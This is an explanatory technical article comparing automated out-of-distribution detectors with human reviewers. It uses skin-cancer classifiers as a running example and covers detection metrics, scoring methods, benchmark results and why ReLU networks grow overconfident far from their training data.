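# Automated out-of-distribution detectors and human recognition of novel inputs compared

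## What counts as a novel input and how noticing one is measured

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples, and in use it will eventually receive an input unlike any of them. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the same source as the training data; an input that does is in-distribution. The model usually returns an answer for both kinds. Out-of-distribution detection is the task, done by software or a person, of recognizing OOD inputs in time for someone to disregard the model's answer.

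*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition in which 64 teams built classifiers from 25,331 magnified photographs of eight skin diseases. The test photographs also showed other conditions, including scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections, which teams could put into a ninth category, "not trained". On average, the 25 best programs instead labelled about a third of the images of harmless conditions outside the eight as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, probably because both tend to be pink. A patient with a scar might then have a needless biopsy unless a detector or a reviewer catches the error. A detector is software that scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those past a threshold. A reviewer is a person who checks the model's cases.

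The programs beat dermatologists on most of the eight diseases but did worse than them on conditions the programs hadn't been trained on. If a model is more accurate than its reviewer on routine cases, it will be right more often when the two disagree about one, so a reviewer who re-decides routine cases makes the results worse. The reviewer is then worth keeping for the exceptions, provided they can tell which cases those are.

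How far the model is ahead depends on the reviewer's expertise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) pooled 19 studies of skin-cancer diagnosis. In the comparison with generalists, the algorithms caught 92.5% of cancers and the generalists 64.6%, though the algorithms also raised more false alarms. In the comparison with expert dermatologists, the algorithms caught 86.3% and the dermatologists 84.2%. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026), which covers only prospective studies, also reports similar overall performance for AI and dermatologists. The argument for having a human review only the exceptions is therefore strongest for non-specialists, who have presumably also seen the fewest rare conditions.

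*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach their users in a form that lets human overseers monitor them with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

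### Kinds of novelty

In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that was missing from the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that has to label an airplane, so none of its available labels is correct. In a covariate shift, the category is familiar but the input looks different. The paper's examples include added noise, typed characters where the training data had handwriting, and cartoons in place of photographs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses another covariate shift, ink that a doctor has drawn on the skin beside a mole, which changes the image but not the mole's category.

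Anthony and colleagues also state the two shifts formally. Write *x* for the input, *y* for its correct label and *p* for probability:

- Covariate shift: *p*_train(*x*) ≠ *p*_test(*x*), while *p*_train(*y*|*x*) = *p*_test(*y*|*x*). The mix of inputs changes, but the right label for any given input stays the same.
- Semantic shift: *p*_train(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*_test(*y*|*x*), while *p*_train(*x*) ≈ *p*_test(*x*). New categories appear among inputs that look much like the old ones.

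The second definition is an idealisation, because a new category nearly always looks somewhat different from the existing ones, as eczema does from melanoma in photographs. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, defines semantic shift by the labels alone, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), and adds that the change must consist of new classes. Without that requirement, a higher proportion of melanoma cases at a clinic than at the training hospital would count as semantic shift.

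Most detection research concerns semantic shift, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them, but classifiers often fail to. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that these inputs also cause errors, although they think it equally unreasonable to reject them all, because models handle many of them correctly. The broader view is more useful for a comparison with human reviewers, who have to catch unreliable answers whatever the cause. A novel input is therefore one that differs from the model's training data in a way that could make its answer unreliable, and both kinds of shift can qualify.

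An odd-looking case isn't necessarily novel in this sense. Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from outlier detection, which identifies inputs that stand out from the rest of the data. An image of a melanoma with a rare shape stands out, but it may still show the same disease as the training images and come from the same clinic and camera.

Novel inputs also vary in how much they resemble the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble it closely, to far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it at all. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, class an unseen skin condition as near-OOD, and an image that is of poor quality or shows no skin problem as far-OOD. *COOkeD* distinguishes them by type of shift: near-OOD images differ only in category, while far-OOD images also differ in general appearance. However, the terms are used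 loosely. Anthony and colleagues note that "near-OOD" usually just means that the detection task is difficult, and if so, detectors do badly on near-OOD inputs by definition. They also doubt that anyone could set an absolute boundary for OOD in advance, because that would require a perfect detector. A detection score is best read as a result for one particular pair of datasets.

### Novel, wrong, or unrecognisable

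Researchers in this field tend to conflate whether an input is novel, whether the model's answer is wrong, and whether the observer can still classify the input. Some invented cases for a classifier trained on eight skin diseases show that these three things are largely independent.

| Image and model's answer | Novel to the model? | Answer wrong? | Can a dermatologist classify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
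| Ordinary mole, labelled a mole | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary mole, labelled melanoma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Melanoma beside ink marks absent from training, labelled melanoma | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eczema, labelled basal cell carcinoma | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Photograph blurred beyond recognition | Yes | Probably | No |

Safety depends most directly on whether the model's answer is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats detecting wrong answers as a separate task, called "out-of-model-scope" detection. The scope of a model *f* is the set of inputs on which it is correct, {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}, where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input inside the scope and reject every input outside it. The scope is specific to one model, so a retrained network will probably make different mistakes and need a different monitor. Novelty, by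 contrast, depends on the training data, so the same inputs are novel to any two networks trained on the same images.

A novelty detector therefore protects against error only indirectly, at best. It should not flag the ordinary mole that the model mislabelled, but it should flag the melanoma with ink marks, even though the model classified it correctly. Whether that flag is a success or a nuisance depends on what the people running the system wanted to know.

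Recognising that something is strange and recognising what it is are also separate abilities. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed how well people named objects in distorted images. In 11 of 65 distortion conditions, people did not do measurably better than guessing among the 16 categories. A person can still see that something is badly wrong with such an image without identifying the object in it. Noticing this is often enough for a reviewer. A doctor who sees that a rash is none of the eight diseases can stop the false cancer diagnosis and send the patient to a colleague who can identify the rash.

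### Novel to whom?

All of this defines novelty by reference to a training set, and a person does not have one. Xu and colleagues put the difficulty plainly. People have no finite, controlled training distribution, only a lifetime of varied experience, so "out-of-distribution for a human" has no clear meaning. (Their own way round it is to grade distorted images by how far human accuracy falls.)

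An input can therefore be novel to the model but familiar to the reviewer, or the reverse. Eczema is not one of the classifier's eight diseases, but dermatologists see it all the time. Dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, is one of the eight, but a reviewer from another specialty may never have knowingly seen one. A new camera may also alter an image in ways that disrupt the model's predictions but that a reviewer can't see.

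Unlike a detector, a doctor who catches the eczema case recognises a familiar condition and knows that the model has no category for it. This takes knowledge of both medicine and the model. A reviewer who knows medicine but not the model's categories may assume that a program that confidently outputs "basal cell carcinoma" has ruled out eczema. Any fair test has to define novelty relative to the model and tell the human participants what the model covers. Combalia and colleagues came close to this by letting their dermatologists practise on training images and offering them the same ninth category as the programs.

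### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) outlines two ways to check that overseers do what Article 14 expects. An inspector with a checklist would ask whether anyone had warned the overseer about trusting AI too much, and whether the system had a stop button. An empirical study would record whether overseers detect faulty outputs while monitoring a system for a set time, and only this method would produce figures comparable with a detector's.

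Describing performance requires two figures. The hit rate is the share of novel inputs that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the observer flags. Neither means much alone, since an observer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an input is flagged as novel. Suppose two novel inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two novel inputs and wrongly flags one of the three ordinary ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both novel inputs without adding a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.25 adds a second false alarm. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under that curve,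 the AUROC, equals the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one. In this example, the novel input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so papers often also report the false-alarm rate at a 95% hit rate. This is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the novel ones. It can be high even when the AUROC is high. If the scores of novel and ordinary inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 43%.

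The abbreviation FPR95 has two meanings in the literature, depending on which inputs count as the "positives". If novel inputs do, it is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones. Zhu and colleagues follow a common convention and treat ordinary inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of novel inputs that go undetected when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The two versions agree when the score curves for ordinary and novel inputs are mirror images of each other, but can differ widely otherwise.

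Which inputs count as ordinary matters at least as much. Standard tests count every image from the familiar categories as ordinary, even those the classifier gets wrong, so a detector's score drops when it flags a misclassified image. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A simple detector that relies on the classifier's confidence in its top answer had an FPR95 27.54% worse than GradNorm, a more elaborate method. When only correctly classified images counted as ordinary, the simple detector was 16.55% better. The ranking reversed because the test had shifted from measuring detection of novel images towards measuring detection of the classifier's errors.

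People rarely give scores. A reviewer who says only "unusual" or "fine" has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, while the detector has a pair of rates for each threshold. The cleanest way to compare them is to set the detector's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matches the reviewer's, then compare their hit rates.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Hit rates and false-alarm rates don't account for how common novel inputs are. If 100 of 100,000 cases are novel, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the novel cases and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags are correct, which is under 2%.

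This detector is very good, with an AUROC of 99% under the bell-curve assumption above. Most of its flags are still wrong because ordinary inputs far outnumber novel ones. The AUROC does not reflect this imbalance because it always compares one novel input with one ordinary one. For even half the flags to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

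A reviewer who checks those flags will open about 54 for each novel case, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Without the detector, one in every thousand inputs the reviewer sees would be novel.

Novel inputs are sometimes more common. In the skin cases that Roy and colleagues used, 26 common conditions made up around 80% of cases, and hundreds of uncommon ones made up the rest. For a classifier trained only on the 26, about one case in five would be novel. With the same 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, a detector would flag 23,000 of 100,000 such cases, and 19,000 of those flags, or 83%, would be correct.

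## How automated detectors score an input

A detector's hit and false-alarm rates depend on how it turns an input into a score. Suppose a photograph of eczema reaches the classifier trained to recognize eight skin diseases. The network first converts the pixels into features, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represent the image. Its last layer combines the features into eight logits, one raw score per disease, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. The classifier outputs the disease with the highest probability. The detector computes a single score from some of these numbers and compares it with a threshold.

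*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes the last step as accepting an input *x* if its score *S*(*x*) is at least the threshold λ, and flagging it otherwise. High scores here mean "familiar", whereas in the earlier AUROC example they meant "novel". The choice changes only the direction of the comparison. Most current detectors are post-hoc, which means engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. The main families differ in which numbers they use and what they assume about familiar inputs.

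### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability:

*S*(*x*) = max over *y* of *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*_y(*x*)) / Σ_i exp(*f*_i(*x*))

Here *f*_i(*x*) is the logit for category *i*. The method needs the probabilities to be lower, on the whole, for novel inputs than for ordinary ones, but they don't have to be accurate. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this score as a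 general-purpose baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

Softmax does lose information, however. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ_i exp(*f*_i(*x*)/*T*)

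The temperature *T* is a constant, usually 1. Consider two inputs to a classifier with three categories:

| Logits | Differences from the largest | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 0, −7, −8 | 99.88% | −8.001 |
| (5, −2, −3) | 0, −7, −8 | 99.88% | −5.001 |

For the first input, the exponentials are about 2,981, 2.7 and 1. Their sum is 2,984.7, whose natural logarithm is 8.001. The largest logit's exponential makes up nearly all of the sum, so the energy is close to the negative of that logit. A softmax detector gives both inputs the same score, but an energy detector with its threshold at −6 would flag the second.

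Higher energy suggests novelty because training raises the logit of the correct category on the training images, which lowers their energy, and nothing comparable happens for images the network never sees. Liu and colleagues also show that, with *T* = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals *E*(*x*) + *f*_max(*x*), where *f*_max is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low *E* and a high *f*_max, so the two terms largely cancel.

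One real example uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories that is also used in tests with people. The classifier gave one of its own test photographs a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, switching from softmax to energy cut the average share of novel images missed from 51.0% to 33.0% over six collections. Energy helped most at that threshold, as average AUROC rose by only about one point, to 91.9%, and softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six collections.

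The sign is easy to confuse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the same formula but wrongly states that novel inputs usually have the lower energy.

Several later methods adjust the features before computing an energy score. ReAct clips unusually large feature values, ASH removes some values and rescales the rest, and SCALE rescales them without removing any. All three rely on novel inputs producing a different pattern of feature values than familiar inputs do, and that pattern varies between networks.

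### Distances between features

Logits describe how the network divides its categories from one another. An input can lie far from all the training data and still fall clearly on one side of every dividing line. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distance in the features instead. Their method has three steps:

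1. Run the training images through the network and average the features for each category *c*, giving a mean μ_c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all categories, which records how much each feature varies around its category's mean and how the features vary together.
3. For a new input with features *h*(*x*), find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category mean: *D*²(*x*) = min over *c* of (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c).

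The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it. If two uncorrelated feature directions have variances of 100 and 1, an input that deviates from the mean by 10 in the first direction scores 10²/100 = 1, and an input that deviates by 3 in the second scores 3²/1 = 9. The first input is farther from the mean in ordinary distance, but it deviates by only one standard deviation, which is common, while the second deviates by three. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag only the second.

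The formula assumes that the features of each category form a multidimensional bell curve and that all categories share the same spread. Under these assumptions, a point at a greater distance has a lower probability density. Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers of the network, since earlier layers sometimes separated novel images better than the last one. In a test with a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the novel images, the softmax score detected 32% of them while accepting 95% of ordinary images, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. The figure rose to 96% when the researchers combined layers, using weights fitted on validation samples, and slightly altered each input before scoring it.

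Real features do not fit the bell-curve assumption perfectly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces one problem to the length of the feature vector, which can correlate strongly with the distance. A novel input with a short feature vector may therefore get a small distance and pass as ordinary. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance lets the detector catch such inputs and brings the features closer to a bell curve.

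*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption. The method rescales all feature vectors to length one, *z* = *h*/‖*h*‖, and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest training example, such as the 50th. A *k* above 1 keeps a single mislabelled training image from making a strange input look familiar. The approach suits categories that form several clusters. If psoriasis on the scalp and psoriasis on the hands have quite different features, their average may lie in an empty region between them, and a Mahalanobis detector would score an input there as typical psoriasis. The drawback is that the system has to store and search the training features.

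### Density and reconstruction models

A more direct approach is to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training images and flag any input with a low value. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, also note that likelihood in high-dimensional image data can fail to track semantic novelty. An image may get a high likelihood for its general visual properties even though it shows an unknown object. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* credits Ren and colleagues (2019) with one remedy, a likelihood ratio. It divides the likelihood under the main model by the likelihood under a second model of general background patterns, which cancels out what the two have in common. The ratio separates familiar from novel inputs better than density alone.

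Density is also limited because it registers any change in the images, including changes that make no difference to the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert's own method combines an estimate of how the training density changes around an input with the classifier's sensitivity to small changes in that input. When they shifted artificial data in different directions, the density score stayed nearly constant, while the classifier's error and the new score both rose and fell with the direction of the shift.

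Reconstruction detectors compress an input and then try to restore it. A compression scheme fitted to familiar inputs should restore them well and novel ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel included an early version of this idea. A common modern form applies principal component analysis to the features. It keeps the directions *P* along which training features vary most and discards the others:

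ĥ = *PP*ᵀ(*h* − μ) + μ, with score ‖*h* − ĥ‖

In the earlier two-direction example, a detector that kept only the direction with variance 100 would restore the deviation of 10 with an error of 0, but would lose the deviation of 3 in the other direction, for an error of 3. Like Mahalanobis distance, it gives a higher score to a modest deviation in a low-variance direction than to a large one in a high-variance direction. However, deviations in the retained directions don't raise its score, however extreme they are, whereas they do increase Mahalanobis distance.

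### Training with sample outliers

The methods described so far use only familiar data. Outlier exposure also trains the network on a collection of unrelated images, called outliers. The network learns its usual task on the familiar images and, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes, learns to assign equal probability to every category on the outliers. Researchers hope it will then do the same for other kinds of novel input.

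Liu and colleagues devised an energy version, which adds two penalties to the normal training loss:

max(0, *E*(*x*_in) − *m*_in)² + max(0, *m*_out − *E*(*x*_out))²

The first penalises a familiar image whose energy rises above a limit *m*_in, and the second penalises an outlier whose energy falls below a limit *m*_out. The outliers came from a very large collection of small web images, with anything that appeared in CIFAR removed. On the same six test collections as before, the miss rate was 33.0% for energy without outlier training, 8.5% with standard outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version.

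These gains are large, but they depend on the sample outliers having something in common with the novel inputs the detector later meets. If the two overlap, the test scores can also overstate how well the detector recognises novelty. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 94.8% for a Mahalanobis detector using two network layers, against 89.7% for nearest neighbours and 88.3% for a group of five networks. However, the final stage of the Mahalanobis detector had been trained on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and one of the three tests used other photographs from the same collection, so the supposedly novel inputs in that test were of a kind already used in training.

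### Detectors built on image-text models

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with captions. They convert images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a fish is near the fish's name. This lets them classify images from a list of category names without labelled training images of those categories.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set out the main ways to turn this into a detector. Let *h*(*x*) be the image's vector, *t* the vector for a label, and *a*(*x*,*t*) = exp(*h*(*x*)·*t*/τ), where the constant τ is 0.01. The method known as MCM takes the softmax over the known category names and uses the highest value, much like Hendrycks and Gimpel's score. NegLabel adds a list of names for things outside the known categories, and scores the image by the share of its similarity that falls on the known names:

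*s*(*x*) = Σ_c *a*(*x*,*t*_c) / (Σ_c *a*(*x*,*t*_c) + Σ_m *a*(*x*,*t̂*_m))

Here *t*_c are the known labels and *t̂*_m the added "negative" labels. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, has a similarity of 0.30 to the known label "electric ray", 0.25 to one other known label and much less to the rest. MCM returns about 99%, because the similarity to "electric ray" is well above the similarity to any other known label. If the negative list includes "Denison barb" with a similarity of 0.32, the known labels' share drops to about 12%, and the detector flags the image.

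The result then depends on what is in the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on 655 photographs that the makers of ImageNet had filed under one of its 1,000 categories, although they belonged to none. One photograph, of the Denison barb, was labelled as an electric ray. The figures below are miss rates when 95% of ordinary images are accepted, averaged over eight image-text models.

| Negative labels | Novel images missed |
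|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words far from every known category | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known category, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the novel objects | 13.8% |

The fourth row uses about 19,600 labels, which came from asking a GPT model for 20 close relatives of each known category. The last row is not a usable detector, since it requires knowing beforehand what is novel. But it shows that the image-text models already represent these objects well enough to separate most of them, and that a shortage of suitable names limits detection.

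### Setting the threshold without examples of novelty

The operator has to choose a threshold before any novel input arrives, and can do so with ordinary data alone. Kozyra and Reinert score a set of held-out training inputs and place the threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores. With 1,000 ordinary inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is set so that 50 of them score as more unusual than it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does the same with nearest-neighbour distances. It computes each reference example's distance to its *k*-th neighbour, sorts the *n* distances, and takes the one at position *n*(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate.

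This procedure sets the false-alarm rate but not the hit rate, which depends on novel inputs that nobody has seen yet. The false-alarm rate holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the ones used to set it. If a hospital replaces its camera, for example, false alarms could rise immediately.

Many methods have settings besides the threshold, and researchers often tune these on images already known to be novel. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that competing methods, including ASH and SCALE, need such tuning, and it compares its own method with their best-tuned results. An operator who has no examples of the novel inputs a detector will face may not reach the published figures for those competing methods.

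### Which methods do best

No single method leads across recent benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet in 56 different ways and ran 21 detectors on every version against eight collections of novel images. SCALE had the best average rank, about 5 out of 21, followed by GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers of the network. Maximum softmax probability ranked low. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best, or nearly so, on the version trained with the original recipe, which their inventors had probably used to develop them. They were much less dependable on the other versions, whereas GRAM lost less than two points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed.

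In the same study, the type of novelty accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the particular pairing of detector and training recipe for 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe alone. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, then declined slightly. The decline occurred because techniques that push accuracy higher, such as training on blends of two images, tend to compress the features and make familiar and novel inputs overlap more. Ray found a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. A training term that packs each category's features tightly improved accuracy but reduced the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%.

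A score's performance also depends on the network's design. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ASH and SCALE fail on ConvNeXt and vision transformers because those networks' features include negative values. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. It sorts the novel images by their distance from the training images in CLIP's vector space.

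| Distance from training data | Leading scores, convolutional network | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and largest logit | No consistent leader |
| Middle | Similarity to category means, distance to decision boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Similarity to category means, distance to decision boundaries, guided nearest neighbours | Mostly reconstruction residuals |

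Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier from eight measurements of how tightly its training features cluster and how well they line up with its last layer. The predictions transferred well from one convolutional network to another, cutting the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. For fine-tuned vision transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one, so operators of those networks still have to rely mostly on trials.

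How well Mahalanobis distance performs relative to other methods depends on the version and the test. In a comparison of older methods in *RankOOD* (2025), the plain version averaged an AUROC of 68.3% over three training sets, against 83.9% for maximum softmax probability. Most of the gap came from the training sets with more categories. The plain version reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.7% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. A variant called relative Mahalanobis averaged 84.2%. In the September 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, versions of Mahalanobis distance with normalised features had the lowest miss rate for six of eight ImageNet classifiers.

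The lead was small, though, and the miss rates were high. The best detector for each classifier missed between 64% and 80% of the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs. For one of the strongest classifiers, the lowest miss rate among 21 detectors was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on a carefully checked collection called NINCO, and 65.0% on the mislabelled photographs. The choice of test images thus affected the results far more than the choice among the better methods did, and near-OOD images were the hardest.

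Detectors may also rank well because of different abilities. Krumpl and colleagues split the ordinary images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Maximum softmax probability separated novel images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM scored 89.7% on both. But GRAM was no better than guessing at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, while softmax reached 84.8%. An operator who mainly wants to catch errors could reasonably prefer softmax, even though it ranks lower. Li and colleagues go further and object that scores of this kind measure something other than whether an input is novel.

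### Large vision-language models

Researchers now also use models that can converse about images, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, to support this work. Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe each candidate photograph for their human annotators, and a GPT model to write the negative labels. Testing such models on novelty is harder because they have no fixed list of categories and their developers rarely disclose the training data, so nobody outside the company can establish that a given image is out-of-distribution.

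Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, worked around this by looking for objects that training probably covered poorly, because they are either incidental to the scene or unusual in form. They took everyday and street photographs with common object categories and used two smaller image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the image. They classed an image-object pair as "hard" if both models gave the correct name a very low score or ranked another name above it, and as "simple" if only one did. People then checked samples. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, which ask whether the image contains the object and, in reversed form, whether it does not.

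All ten models that Lin and colleagues tested did worse on these items. GPT-4o answered 92% of ordinary items correctly, 73% of simple ones and 65% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's figures were 91%, 72% and 64%. Several open models mostly failed by overlooking objects that were present. LLaVA-NeXT detected 84% of such objects in ordinary items but 41% in hard ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on hard items by about ten points but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92% to 78%.

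Part of this decline comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the items. They selected images on which two related models had done badly, and a small or half-hidden object is hard to see whether or not it is novel. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other image-text models changed the accuracies by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the result does not depend on that pair, although the replacements work on similar principles. The tested models, which include GPT-4o from 2024, are also well behind current ones.

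OODBench measures how often a model correctly answers questions about difficult images, not whether it can flag them. The questions allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model could not respond that an image was too unusual to judge.

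## Why models are confident about inputs unlike their training data

Most image classifiers cannot answer "none of these". A classifier could still indicate uncertainty by dividing the probability evenly among the known categories, but researchers found in 2014 that classifiers often assign nearly all of it to one category, even when the image shows nothing recognisable.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes an evolutionary algorithm that searched for images a classifier would label with high confidence. The algorithm made random changes to an image, ran the result through the classifier, and kept the changes that raised the confidence for some category. With a classifier of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced patterns resembling static that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Static was less effective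 against AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 categories was 21.6%, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. The median was 88.1% when the search built images from symmetrical and repeating shapes instead.

Many of those images contained a feature of the category. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only what distinguishes its categories. If baseballs are the only training images with red stitching, the stitching is enough for the classifier to label an image "baseball". In a space with thousands of dimensions, the region the classifier assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region real baseballs occupy.

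Retraining the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra category did not help, even after 15 repetitions, because the search always found new ones. Retraining the ImageNet network in the same way lowered its median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of image generator into the "fooling" category, so it had learned to detect the generator's style more than unfamiliar images in general.

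A clinic is unlikely to receive a pattern optimised to make a classifier confident, but ordinary photographs produce a milder version of the effect. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers, and 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose categories it had never seen.

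### How confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues also proved that one common type of network becomes more confident, not less, as an input moves very far from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The argument has four steps:

1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. While none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own *V* and *a*.
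2. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising category *k* and any other category *l* is α⟨*v*_k − *v*_l, *x*⟩ + *a*_k − *a*_l, where *v*_k is the row of *V* for category *k*. This gap grows without limit.
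4. The softmax probability of *k* equals 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one term in the sum for each other category. As the gaps grow, every term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1.

If there are two categories and the gap between their logits equals the input's distance from the origin, confidence is 50% at the origin, 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Dividing the logits by a temperature, a common way of making softmax less confident, only increases the distance at which confidence becomes this high. With a temperature of 10, confidence reaches 99.995% at a distance of 100 instead of 10.

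The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks that use ReLU or the similar "leaky" ReLU. It requires that no two categories have identical rows in *V*, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. It holds for almost every direction, except those where two categories tie for the fastest rise. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. It does not cover vision transformers either, because they use other operations.

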